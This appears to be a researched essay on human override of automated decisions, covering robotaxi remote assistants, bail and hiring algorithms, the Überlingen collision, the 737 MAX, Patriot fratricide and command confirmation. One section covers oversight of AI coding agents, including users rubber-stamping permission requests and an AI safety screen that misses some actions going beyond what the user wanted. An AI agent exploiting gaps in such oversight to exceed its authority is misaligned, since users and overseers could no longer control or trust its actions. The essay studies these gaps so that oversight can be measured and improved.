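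Tesla gives its remote staff more authority. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned the operators in 2026, the company said that its staff could take direct control of a car at low speed as a last resort. A passenger therefore can't tell from the term "remote assistance" whether staff only give advice or can also take control.

A remote assistant who only advises an automated car can still have real authority. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to a preliminary report by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Waymo's cars can reject an assistant's answer, but a car that sends a query because its software is uncertain has little basis for doing so.

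Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Nobody could watch 43 cars at once, so the arrangement works only because each car rarely needs help and different cars usually need it at different times.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But some cars also sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

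Suppose a fleet of cars has 70 assistants who each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 questions a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new question takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant. The game models in which a robot asks its supervisor mostly treat the penalty for asking as fixed, but in a fleet it rises with the number of other cars asking, and one event can make them all uncertain at the same moment.

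Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests to the assistants. More staff would also have helped, but the company would have had to pay them to be idle on ordinary days. The change makes sense if the assistants were confirming what the cars had already worked out correctly. That depends on how often an assistant said no, which Waymo did not publish. Markey also reported that the operators he questioned would not say how often their cars needed help.

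### Judges who override a risk score

Radar data show when a pilot ignored an advisory, but not whether the pilot was right to ignore it. Economists have made more progress on judging such decisions in courts, where many judges decide similar cases and the files record what happened afterward.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies American bail decisions. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will commit misconduct before trial and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. A judge who overrides it may have noticed something in court that the algorithm has no data on, or may be making a mistake.

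Comparing the outcomes of individual overrides doesn't work, because some of those outcomes are never observed. If a judge releases someone against the recommendation, the file later shows whether that person committed misconduct, but if the judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

The researchers worked around this problem by comparing judges' whole caseloads. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone, so the researchers could use their cases to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. They could then estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release and had released the same share of defendants as a given judge.

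For example, suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those 80 commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores, 16 would have committed misconduct. The judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate overall, even if some of them were right. If only 14 of the judge's 80 had committed misconduct, the judge must have had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The comparison has to hold the release rate fixed, because a judge could otherwise look better just by detaining more people.

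When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Most of those who did worse did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant private information, while the others overreacted to striking events.

Ending judges' right to override would discard what the best tenth know, even though the average result alone favors ending it. A court could instead measure each judge's overrides and tell the judges the results, although it would need many cases per judge to distinguish skill from luck. Predicting misconduct accurately is also only part of a judge's job. A judge may release a defendant because detention would cost a family its only income, and this study would count that as an error if the defendant then missed a hearing.

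### Managers who override a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, in which staff often leave within months. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. After the companies introduced the test, new staff stayed about 15 per cent longer.

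The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went without an offer. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more exceptions ended up with staff who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their staff should have stayed longer.

A second check compared individual workers. Some green applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job later, and they stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired in their place. If the manager had been right about them, they should have left sooner. On average, then, the managers' exceptions reflected bias or error more than useful private information.

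The result depends on the companies wanting workers who stayed. Length of service is a reasonable measure because replacing staff was expensive, but a manager might have preferred a quick worker who would soon leave to a slow one who would stay. The result also doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake, because the researchers measured managers' overall tendency to make exceptions.

Neither method transfers easily to pilots. Judges and managers make hundreds of comparable decisions, and a bad one usually becomes apparent within months. A pilot may receive only a handful of advisories in a career, and almost all of those encounters end safely whatever the pilot does.

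### Approving the actions of coding agents

Coding agents produce far more decisions than courts or employers do. An agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and the software can log every answer.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Users can also switch to automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

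Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Miller's terms, users replace approval authority with override authority. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would produce more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. The data also come from the company that sells the product, and outsiders can't check them.

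An approval rate of 93 per cent could mean that the agent's proposals are good or that users barely read them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. One user reads them all and refuses the 50 harmful ones, along with 20 harmless ones. Another refuses 70 at random. Both approve 93 per cent of requests, but the first user approves no harmful ones and the second approves about 46.

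To tell these users apart, a developer needs separate approval rates for good and bad requests. The most direct way is to insert requests known to be bad, in a setting where approving them does no damage, and count how many the user catches. This applies Skitka's method in the workplace, and users would have to agree to it. Another way is to have experts review a random sample of approved actions afterwards. That doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but a sample of ordinary requests may contain very few harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find ten.

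Response times are easier to collect. A user who approves a 300-line change in two seconds hasn't read it. A slow response is much weaker evidence that the user did read it, because they may have been doing something else.

Because users approve 93 per cent of requests, Anthropic had a second AI model screen the agent's actions and block those that seem dangerous. In the company's tests, the screen wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Nobody has published a miss rate for users, so it is unclear whether the screen is better or worse than they are.

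## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators combine evidence from flight recorders, radio tapes, computer memory and interviews, so they can often establish what information each person and machine had when their orders conflicted.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots on board. All 71 people died. The wreckage fell near Überlingen in southern Germany, but the Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for that airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's federal accident investigators, reconstructs the last minutes almost second by second.

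Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. The controller had to keep them at least 7 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. To do that with a normal descent, he needed to order one of them down at least 103 seconds before the collision, but he gave the order a minute too late.

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians were reorganising the control sectors that night and had put the radar into a reduced mode. This removed a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't realise the alert was missing, and nothing on his screen indicated it. He was also using a second workstation, on a different radio frequency, to guide a delayed Airbus towards another airport, and lost time trying to phone that airport on a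 faulty line.

Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert 128 seconds before the collision. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but the technicians had switched off the direct lines. They had the information in time, but they had no authority over either aircraft and couldn't reach the one person who had that authority.

An instructor in the right-hand seat commanded the Tupolev, while a captain under his supervision flew it. A copilot with no official duties sat behind them. The table shows the last 50 seconds.

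| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | The collision avoidance units in both aircraft warn of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | His message ends, and the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. At the same moment, the Tupolev's unit issues an advisory to climb and the Boeing's unit issues one to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and starts to descend |
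| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 22 | The Boeing's unit issues an advisory to descend faster |
| about 20 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is to their right, when it is to their left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent to Zurich |
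| 8 | The Tupolev's unit issues an advisory to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

### What each side knew

The controller could see both aircraft on radar but had no information about the advisories. His screen updated every 12 seconds. The update 20 seconds before the collision showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned altitude, within the normal tolerance. The next update showed a clear descent, but only eight seconds remained. He had seen the Tupolev start down, considered the problem solved and gone back to the Airbus. The Airbus crew were calling him when the Boeing's crew reported their descent, and he didn't hear the report.

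The Boeing's crew followed their advisory to descend. The copilot was out of his seat when it came, so the captain had to fly the manoeuvre alone, and the controller's second order to the Tupolev then kept the frequency busy. The crew therefore took 23 seconds to report their descent. The BFU considered that delay long in general but concluded that the crew had reacted correctly.

The Tupolev's crew had more information than anyone else. They had noticed the Boeing on their display more than two minutes before the collision, they could see its lights, and they had both the order and the advisory. But they apparently didn't realise that the Boeing was descending too. Both crews were using the same frequency, so the Tupolev's crew could have learned this from the Boeing crew's report, but none of them reacted to it. The investigators thought the message was hard to understand or the crew were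 under too much stress to take it in.

The two collision avoidance units exchanged data so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. Investigators found that the Tupolev's unit had recorded the Boeing's advisory to descend as soon as it was issued, 36 seconds before the collision. That information should have settled the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit, but the display showed the crew the other aircraft's position, relative altitude and vertical trend, not its advisory. Neither unit had any information about the controller's order.

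The BFU could not determine why the instructor, who died in the collision, followed the controller instead of the collision avoidance system. It suggested that he trusted controllers highly, doubted the system, or didn't know that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. The timing probably mattered as well. The controller's order began seven seconds before the advisory, so the aircraft was already starting down when the crew heard "climb". The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first. The copilot mentioned the advisory again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody acted on it.

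Either order alone could have prevented the accident. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have averted the collision if the collision avoidance system had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet. Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, called the use of the system a necessary cause of the collision. He estimated that without it the Tupolev would have passed some 600 feet below the Boeing, though the collision altitude suggests a gap of about 1,100 feet. The aircraft would also have missed each other if the Tupolev had climbed instead. In this encounter, it was more important that both crews give priority to the same source than that the source be the controller or the machine.

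### Contradictory manuals

The rules at the time did not ensure that they would. The BFU collected the guidance that was in print then, and the table summarises some of it.

| Document | Guidance to pilots |
|---|---|
| Flight procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Pilots keep full authority to use their best judgement |
| ICAO technical annex | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory |
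| Manufacturer's pilot guide | The system is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory unless they invoke emergency authority |
| Tupolev manual, one passage | Looking out and obeying controllers are the most important protection, and the system is an additional aid |
| Tupolev manual, another passage | Manoeuvres opposite to an advisory are prohibited |
| German aeronautical guide | Pilots should follow an advisory unless they can see the other aircraft and judge that no change of path is needed, and should never manoeuvre the opposite way |
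| Leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities | If a controller and an advisory conflict, pilots should follow the advisory |

The leaflet gave the clearest answer, but it was not legally binding on either operator because neither operator's country belonged to the organisation that issued it. The manufacturer's guide also covered conflicts with a controller, but the word "backup" suggested that the system mattered only when air traffic control was unavailable, and a passage in the Tupolev manual said almost exactly that.

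Ladkin argued that descending was the only choice consistent with all the procedures that applied to the Tupolev's crew, once their exceptions were taken into account. This is hard to accept, because the crew's own manual prohibited a manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, and the German guide ruled it out even for a pilot who could see the other aircraft. A better criticism of the procedures is that the crew had half a minute to act and had to work out which of several passages took precedence.

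Differences in training made the contradiction worse. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, while the Tupolev's pilots had studied the system in a classroom and on a parked aircraft. Their airline said they had never received an advisory in flight.

ICAO also barred controllers from changing an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported an advisory. But this rule depended on a radio message, and for the first 23 seconds after the advisories at Überlingen, the controller had no way of knowing about them. Sending advisories directly to his screen would have removed that delay.

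### The Japanese near miss and the 2003 rule

Much the same thing had happened over Japan 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller saw that two Japan Airlines aircraft were converging near 37,000 feet. He meant to order flight 958, a DC-10, to descend, but gave the number of the other aircraft, flight 907, a Boeing 747, whose crew began to descend. The 747's collision avoidance unit then advised a climb, while the DC-10's advised a descent.

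The captain of the 747 had already started down and could see the other aircraft, so he kept descending. The DC-10's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended towards each other. A supervising controller stepped in but used a flight number that didn't exist. The 747's captain dived below the DC-10, and the aircraft passed within about 135 metres of each other. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people on the 747, but all 677 on the two aircraft survived.

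Japan's accident investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the collision at Überlingen, and called on ICAO to make clear that advisories take precedence. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October. In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller has told them otherwise. They may refuse if following it would endanger the aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

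### Why the advisory takes precedence

The collision avoidance units have fresher data than the controller, because they recalculate the time to the closest approach every second. The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 365 metres per second, so they came about 4.4 kilometres closer between updates of the controller's screen. The units also detected that the Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so they sent the Boeing down. The controller sent the Tupolev down, which was also reasonable because its flight strip already showed 35,000 feet for the next part of its route. Together, the two instructions brought the aircraft to the same altitude.

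The units also coordinate their advisories, whereas the controller had given an order to only one of the aircraft. Refusing an advisory is therefore more dangerous than it looks from inside one cockpit, because a pilot who flies the opposite way is probably moving in the same direction as the other aircraft, whose crew are following their own advisory. The BFU argued that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it, but the European radar data show that they often don't.

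The crew also have no time to consult the controller. At high altitude, an advisory comes about 35 seconds before the predicted closest approach, and the system is designed for pilots to respond within five seconds. An aircraft that then accelerates normally to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute will have climbed or descended about 710 feet by the closest approach. If the crew spend another 15 seconds asking the controller, that distance falls to about 340 feet.

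Looking out of the window is a poor substitute for a collision-avoidance advisory, at least at night. To the Tupolev crew, the Boeing looked about as large as a 2-millimetre dot a metre away when the advisory came. They could see its lights but couldn't reliably judge its altitude or direction. The BFU accepted the principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but pointed out that in this situation the pilot has no better basis for it than the advisory.

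The exceptions cover cases where another system has better information about a more urgent danger. Ground proximity, stall and wind shear warnings all take precedence over an advisory. The collision avoidance system also stops issuing climb and descend advisories below about 1,000 feet. It can't help with an aircraft that has no working transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude, so controllers and pilots still have to prevent those collisions.

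### Criticism of the system's design

The collision avoidance system could reverse an advisory if the first one was not working. At Überlingen, the Boeing would then have received an advisory to climb and the Tupolev, which was already descending, an advisory to descend, but the units never issued a reversal. Among other conditions, the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and they stayed within 100 feet as they descended.

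The designers had made the conditions for reversing an advisory strict because frequent reversals would undermine pilots' trust. Ladkin objected that two aircraft closing at 700 knots while matching each other's altitude were an obvious case for a reversal, so the conditions must be wrong. He was right. A later version of the software, which became compulsory in Europe in December 2015, can reverse an advisory when two aircraft stay close together in altitude as they climb or descend. People may not obey a machine even when it has been given precedence, so it must be designed to handle disobedience.

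Ladkin also opposed making advisories mandatory. Researchers had proved the method correct for two aircraft, but it was known to fail for some larger groups, and he could not establish whether it always worked for three. An advisory might also send a pilot toward an aircraft that the controller could see but the system had not detected.

Ladkin used the controller's mistake at Überlingen as an example. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing on their left, so when the controller wrongly reported traffic on their right, this implied a third aircraft, at or above their altitude. In that case, descending towards the aircraft they could see might have been more sensible than climbing towards one they couldn't. Ladkin did not claim that the crew reasoned this way. Such reasoning is also unlikely to explain their original choice, because the controller gave the false position about 13 seconds after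 the instructor had rejected the advisory. At most, it explains why they did not change their minds.

The problem he describes could still occur, and a strict rule would then be wrong, but he doesn't estimate how often this happens. Most encounters involve only two aircraft, and in those a shared rule prevents the kind of disagreement that killed 71 people. On this evidence, ICAO was right to give advisories precedence, though this conclusion depends on good data, coordination and little harm when the system is wrong.

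### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents show what can happen without those conditions. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s when its nose was very high. MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS activated when there was no danger.

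The Lion Air pilots had the formal authority to stop MCAS. They could counter each movement with a switch on the control column, and two other switches would cut off the electric motor. But MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the control-column switch. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had to diagnose the effects of a system they had never heard of, while the faulty sensor that triggered it also set off several other warnings.

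Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault as an ordinary runaway of the tail motor. In September 2019, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board criticised this assumption because Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would cause. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, the safety case depended on the probability of a timely human response, which Boeing had measured under conditions that were too easy.

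The Ethiopian crew knew more than the crew in the first accident, because Boeing and the American regulator had since issued instructions. They used the cut-off switches to turn off the motor that moved the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that moved it manually. The flight data indicate that they switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had the authority to override MCAS and knew how, but by then that wasn't enough to regain control.

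The reasons for following a collision avoidance advisory did not apply to MCAS. It did not have better information than the pilots, whose other instruments could have shown that the nose was not too high. It had no other aircraft to coordinate with, and its mistakes were serious. Boeing's redesign addressed most of these problems. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree substantially, acts only once each time it detects a high angle, and can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

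### The Patriot losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar transmitters. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

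In the first case, the battery's crew decided to fire. A British inquiry found that they had received no reply when they checked electronically whether the aircraft was friendly, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery was also operating without its full communications equipment, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that could have corrected the computer's mistake. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

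The second case involved a misunderstanding about what the machine was authorised to do. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how an officer who had not yet decided to fire ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they were needed. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without a further order.

A task force of the U.S. Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would help only if they also had information of their own.

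These crews had as little time as the pilots at Überlingen, because a real missile would have reached them within a minute or so. But a false collision advisory usually changes an aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet, whereas a false missile warning can lead to the death of a friendly crew. A short deadline therefore doesn't by itself justify letting a machine make the final decision.

### The cases that investigators never see

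Counting these accidents cannot establish whether people or machines should usually prevail, because investigators examine failures and rarely see the overrides that prevented one. Suppose pilots reject 100 faulty commands from an automated system and 5 correct ones, and each of the 5 wrong rejections causes an accident. The accident files would then include all 5 wrong rejections and none of the 100 justified ones.

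Investigators reconstructed one of those missing cases, a successful override, only because the Lion Air aircraft involved crashed the next morning. On the evening before the accident, a different crew had met the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-off switches and flew on to Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

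Luck also affects which cases lead to changes. The Japanese near miss had nearly the same cause as the Überlingen collision and involved almost ten times as many people, but ICAO had not changed its rule by the time of the collision. A study of only fatal accidents would leave out the earlier warning.

The findings about a single accident depend on where the investigators begin. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, noted that the report's timeline started less than 14 minutes before the collision and concentrated on the two cockpits. He started his at 17:50, when the controllers came on duty, and decided that even this was too late to cover the planning of the technical work. The shorter timeline emphasizes the instructor's choice between two orders, while the longer one includes the managers' decision to let technicians remove the controller's alert and telephone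 lines without first assessing the risk. Johnson thought that the BFU had given too little attention to this decision.

Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a decision. The instructor on the Tupolev had an urgent order from a controller, an advisory that contradicted it, and about half a minute before the collision. The BFU accepted that his decision could have seemed correct to him at the time.

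## Checking that an instruction was carried out

The controller at Überlingen had learned that the Tupolev's crew were obeying him, not that his order was working. A supervisor may want to know five things about an instruction:

- *Arrival*: the subordinate system received it.
- *Understanding*: the system took it to mean what the supervisor meant.
- *Acceptance*: the system intends to carry it out.
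- *Execution*: the system carried it out.
- *Effect*: the result was the one the supervisor wanted.

An instruction can fail at several steps, and a confirmation is evidence only about the steps that come before it. Suppose the office orders the pumping station to open valve 4. The controller might misread the order as valve 14, or read it correctly and reject it because of a leak. It might accept the order and send current to a motor that has seized. Or the valve might open and the water run out through a cracked pipe.

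The table shows what confirms each step in five kinds of system.

| | Train order | Engine telegraph | Air traffic control | Circuit breaker | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Operator's repetition | Reply pointer | "Roger" | Reply to "select" | Report on radio frames |
| Understanding | Operator's repetition | Reply pointer | Readback | Command repeated in the reply | "Acceptance" report |
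| Acceptance | Crew's signature | Reply pointer | "Wilco" | Positive reply after checks | "Start" report |
| Execution | Times at which trains pass stations | Propeller speed and direction | Aircraft's track and altitude | Position contacts | "Completion" report and telemetry |
| Effect | Trains meet at the right place | Ship's movement | Distance between aircraft | Current and voltage | Tracking from the ground |

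### Train orders and signals

For about a century, dispatchers on North American single-track railways controlled trains they couldn't see by sending orders to station operators, first by telegraph and later by telephone. A typical order told two trains at which station to meet. If the crews had different versions, the trains could collide, so the Standard Code, the American railways' model rulebook, laid down a procedure:

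1. The dispatcher sent the order to all the stations concerned, at the same time if possible.
2. Each operator wrote it down and repeated it from the written copy, while the other operators listened for differences.
3. For the stricter kind of order, known as Form 31, the conductor signed the copy and the operator sent the signature to the dispatcher.
4. The dispatcher replied "complete" and gave the time. Only then could the train act on the order.

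If the line failed after an operator had repeated the order but before the dispatcher replied "complete", the order still held the train in place. A broken wire therefore delayed the train instead of letting it run on an order that the other crew had never received. The less strict Form 19 needed no signature, so a crew could pick it up without stopping. This saved time, but the dispatcher no longer knew whether the crew had the order.

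To check that instructions were carried out, the dispatcher relied on operators along the line, who reported when each train passed. These reports did not depend on the train crew.

In British signal boxes, signallers check a signal they can't see by looking at a small repeater, which shows the signal's position using contacts on the arm itself. Points, the movable rails at a junction, are more dangerous, because the motor may run without moving the rails if a rod is broken. Detectors therefore sense the position of the rails, and the interlocking keeps the signal at danger until the rails are fully in place. This is safer than a light on a panel, which someone would have to notice.

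Train drivers do not reply to signals, so a signaller learns that a driver has misread one only when the train enters the next section of track and its wheels short-circuit a small current in the rails.

### The engine telegraph

On a ship with a traditional engine telegraph, an officer on the bridge moves a handle to an order such as "half astern". This moves a pointer in the engine room and rings a bell. The engineer answers by moving a second handle to the same order, which moves a reply pointer on the bridge. If the reply doesn't match the order, the officer discovers the misunderstanding before the engine has responded.

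But the reply handle doesn't control the engine. An engineer can answer "astern" and then start the engine ahead by mistake, or the engine may not start at all. SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, requires the telegraph to show orders and responses on the bridge and in the engine room, and requires larger ships to have bridge instruments for the propeller's speed and thrust. Even these instruments show only whether the order was carried out. A heavy ship keeps moving forward long after its propeller starts turning astern, so it may still hit the quay.

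On many modern ships the bridge lever controls the engine directly. An engineer can no longer misread the order, but the officer no longer gets a reply from someone who might have questioned it, and so relies more on the propeller instruments to check that the order was carried out.

### Readback in air traffic control

International rules require pilots to read back altitudes, headings, speeds, runway clearances and other safety-related instructions, and controllers to listen to the readback and correct any errors. In the standard vocabulary, "roger" means only that the pilot received the message, while "wilco" means that the pilot understood it and will comply.

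In the 1990s, researchers analysed about 48 hours of tape from each of three kinds of American air traffic control facility: en-route centres, approach control and towers. Fewer than 1 per cent of clearances led to communication errors. Across these studies, pilots read back at most about 1 per cent of messages incorrectly, and controllers left 40 per cent of those errors uncorrected. At those rates, no more than about one message in 250 ended in an uncorrected error. That is still a lot in a busy system, because with about one readback error an hour on each frequency, one would go uncorrected every two and a half hours.

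A later study of approach control found errors in 6 per cent of readbacks, and controllers didn't correct 92 per cent of those errors. That would leave an uncorrected error in about one readback in 18. The study used a different method, so the difference from the earlier result doesn't show that readback got worse. For example, a count that includes small omissions would contain many errors that no controller would bother to correct. Errors also increased with the complexity of the message, which led researchers to recommend shorter messages.

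Readback works less well when the controller has made the mistake. In the 2001 near miss in Japan, the crew of the 747 correctly read back an order that the trainee had meant for the other aircraft. To catch such a mistake, the controller has to compare the readback with what he intended to say, but people tend to hear what they expect.

The controller checks that an instruction was carried out by watching the aircraft on radar. This evidence is only partly independent of the aircraft, because the radar measures its position but the altitude on the screen comes from the aircraft's own altimeter through its transponder. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) notes that these altitude reports are the only data source that the collision avoidance system shares with the controllers' conflict alert. An error in them could therefore affect both.

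### Select before operate

A power company's control room may have to open a circuit breaker a hundred kilometres away. Opening the wrong one could black out a town, and closing the wrong one could electrify a line that people are repairing. Many control systems therefore split the command in two, an arrangement called *select before operate*:

1. The control room sends a "select" message that identifies the breaker and usually the operation.
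2. The device at the substation checks the message, reserves the breaker and replies.
3. The control room compares the reply with the original command.
4. It sends "operate". The device acts only if this message matches the selection and arrives before a timer runs out.

In DNP3, a communication protocol common among North American utilities, the device's reply repeats the selected command, much like a readback. This check catches a corrupted message but not an operator's choice of the wrong breaker, because the device will repeat the wrong command as it was sent.

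A successful reply to an "operate" command means only that the device has accepted, started or queued the command. With the "enhanced security" option in IEC 61850, an international standard for substations, the device also monitors the breaker's position and reports whether it changed in time. The device usually reads the position from two contacts that the breaker's mechanism moves in opposite directions. If the breaker sticks halfway, the contacts match neither "open" nor "closed".

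A circuit breaker's position indicators can be wrong if the linkage to the contacts breaks. A current meter on the line gives better evidence that the breaker has opened, but a reading of zero could also mean that nobody is using power. Repair crews therefore test for voltage where they will work, whatever the control room tells them.

### Spacecraft commands

The European *Packet Utilisation Standard* lets ground controllers request separate reports when a spacecraft accepts a command, starts it, makes progress and completes it. Each report has a failure version with a code for the reason. "Acceptance" here is closer to "understanding" in the table, because it means the onboard software has checked that the command is intact and of a type it can handle. A separate protocol reports whether the radio frames arrived in order.

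The separate reports help controllers decide whether to repeat a command. Suppose they order a spacecraft near Mars to fire a thruster for ten seconds, and the signal takes 15 minutes each way. If half an hour passes without a completion report, the command may have got lost, or the thruster may have fired and the report got lost. Sending the command again would be harmless in the first case but would double the manoeuvre in the second. If the software reports that it rejected the command, the controllers can safely try again. If the last report was "started", they need to find out what happened before resending the command.

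All these reports come from the spacecraft's own software, and "completed" may mean only that a routine reached its last line. For a thruster firing, ground stations can work out the change in speed from the change in the radio signal's frequency. For a heater, controllers can check whether it draws current and then whether the temperature rises.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened, as designed. The reactor shut down and the pressure fell. About 13 seconds into the accident, the control system cut the power that held the valve open. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping.

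The company had added a light for this valve to the control room after an incident the year before. The light was on while the control system was sending power to open the valve, and off otherwise. It went out on time, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had stopped sending power.

The operators could have discovered their mistake from other instruments. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but they attributed the heat to a leak that had been there for some time. The gauges on the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main control panel, out of the operators' sight. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

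The operators' mistake about the valve also affected how they interpreted the plant's other signals. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding water. An instrument showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank below the relief valve, and the operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The water level in the reactor core was falling, but no instrument measured it. The automatic response was correct, but the operators had the final say and overrode it because they misunderstood the plant's condition.

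Over a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. After more than two hours, a supervisor who had come in to help suspected the valve, and the operators closed a backup valve in the same pipe. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity reached the surroundings. The light was only one cause. The president's commission on the accident also criticised the operators' training, the procedures and the layout of the control room.

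The American nuclear regulator then required plants to have a positive indication of such valves' position, from either a position detector or a measurement of flow in the discharge pipe.

### Why the indication has to be independent

An indication helps to detect a fault only if it is more likely to appear with the fault than without it, or less likely. In terms of odds,

odds of a stuck valve after the reading = odds before × P(reading | stuck) / P(reading | closed).

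Once the control system had cut the power, the light at Three Mile Island would be off whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so seeing it off didn't change the odds that the valve had stuck. If a valve sticks 2 per cent of the time, the chance that it had stuck was 2 per cent both before and after anyone looked at the light. A second light on the same wire or a second operator looking at the light would have added no information.

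Suppose a flow meter in the discharge pipe misses 5 per cent of open valves and wrongly shows flow for 1 per cent of closed ones. If it shows no flow, the chance of a stuck valve falls from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If it shows flow, the chance rises to about 66 per cent. About a third of the alarms would be false, but closing the backup valve for a few minutes does much less harm than losing the coolant.

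Two instruments can also share a weakness, such as a power supply. If each misses 5 per cent of faults independently, both will miss the same fault only 0.25 per cent of the time. But if a failed power supply disables both in 4 per cent of cases, both will miss at least 4 per cent of faults, so the second instrument adds little.

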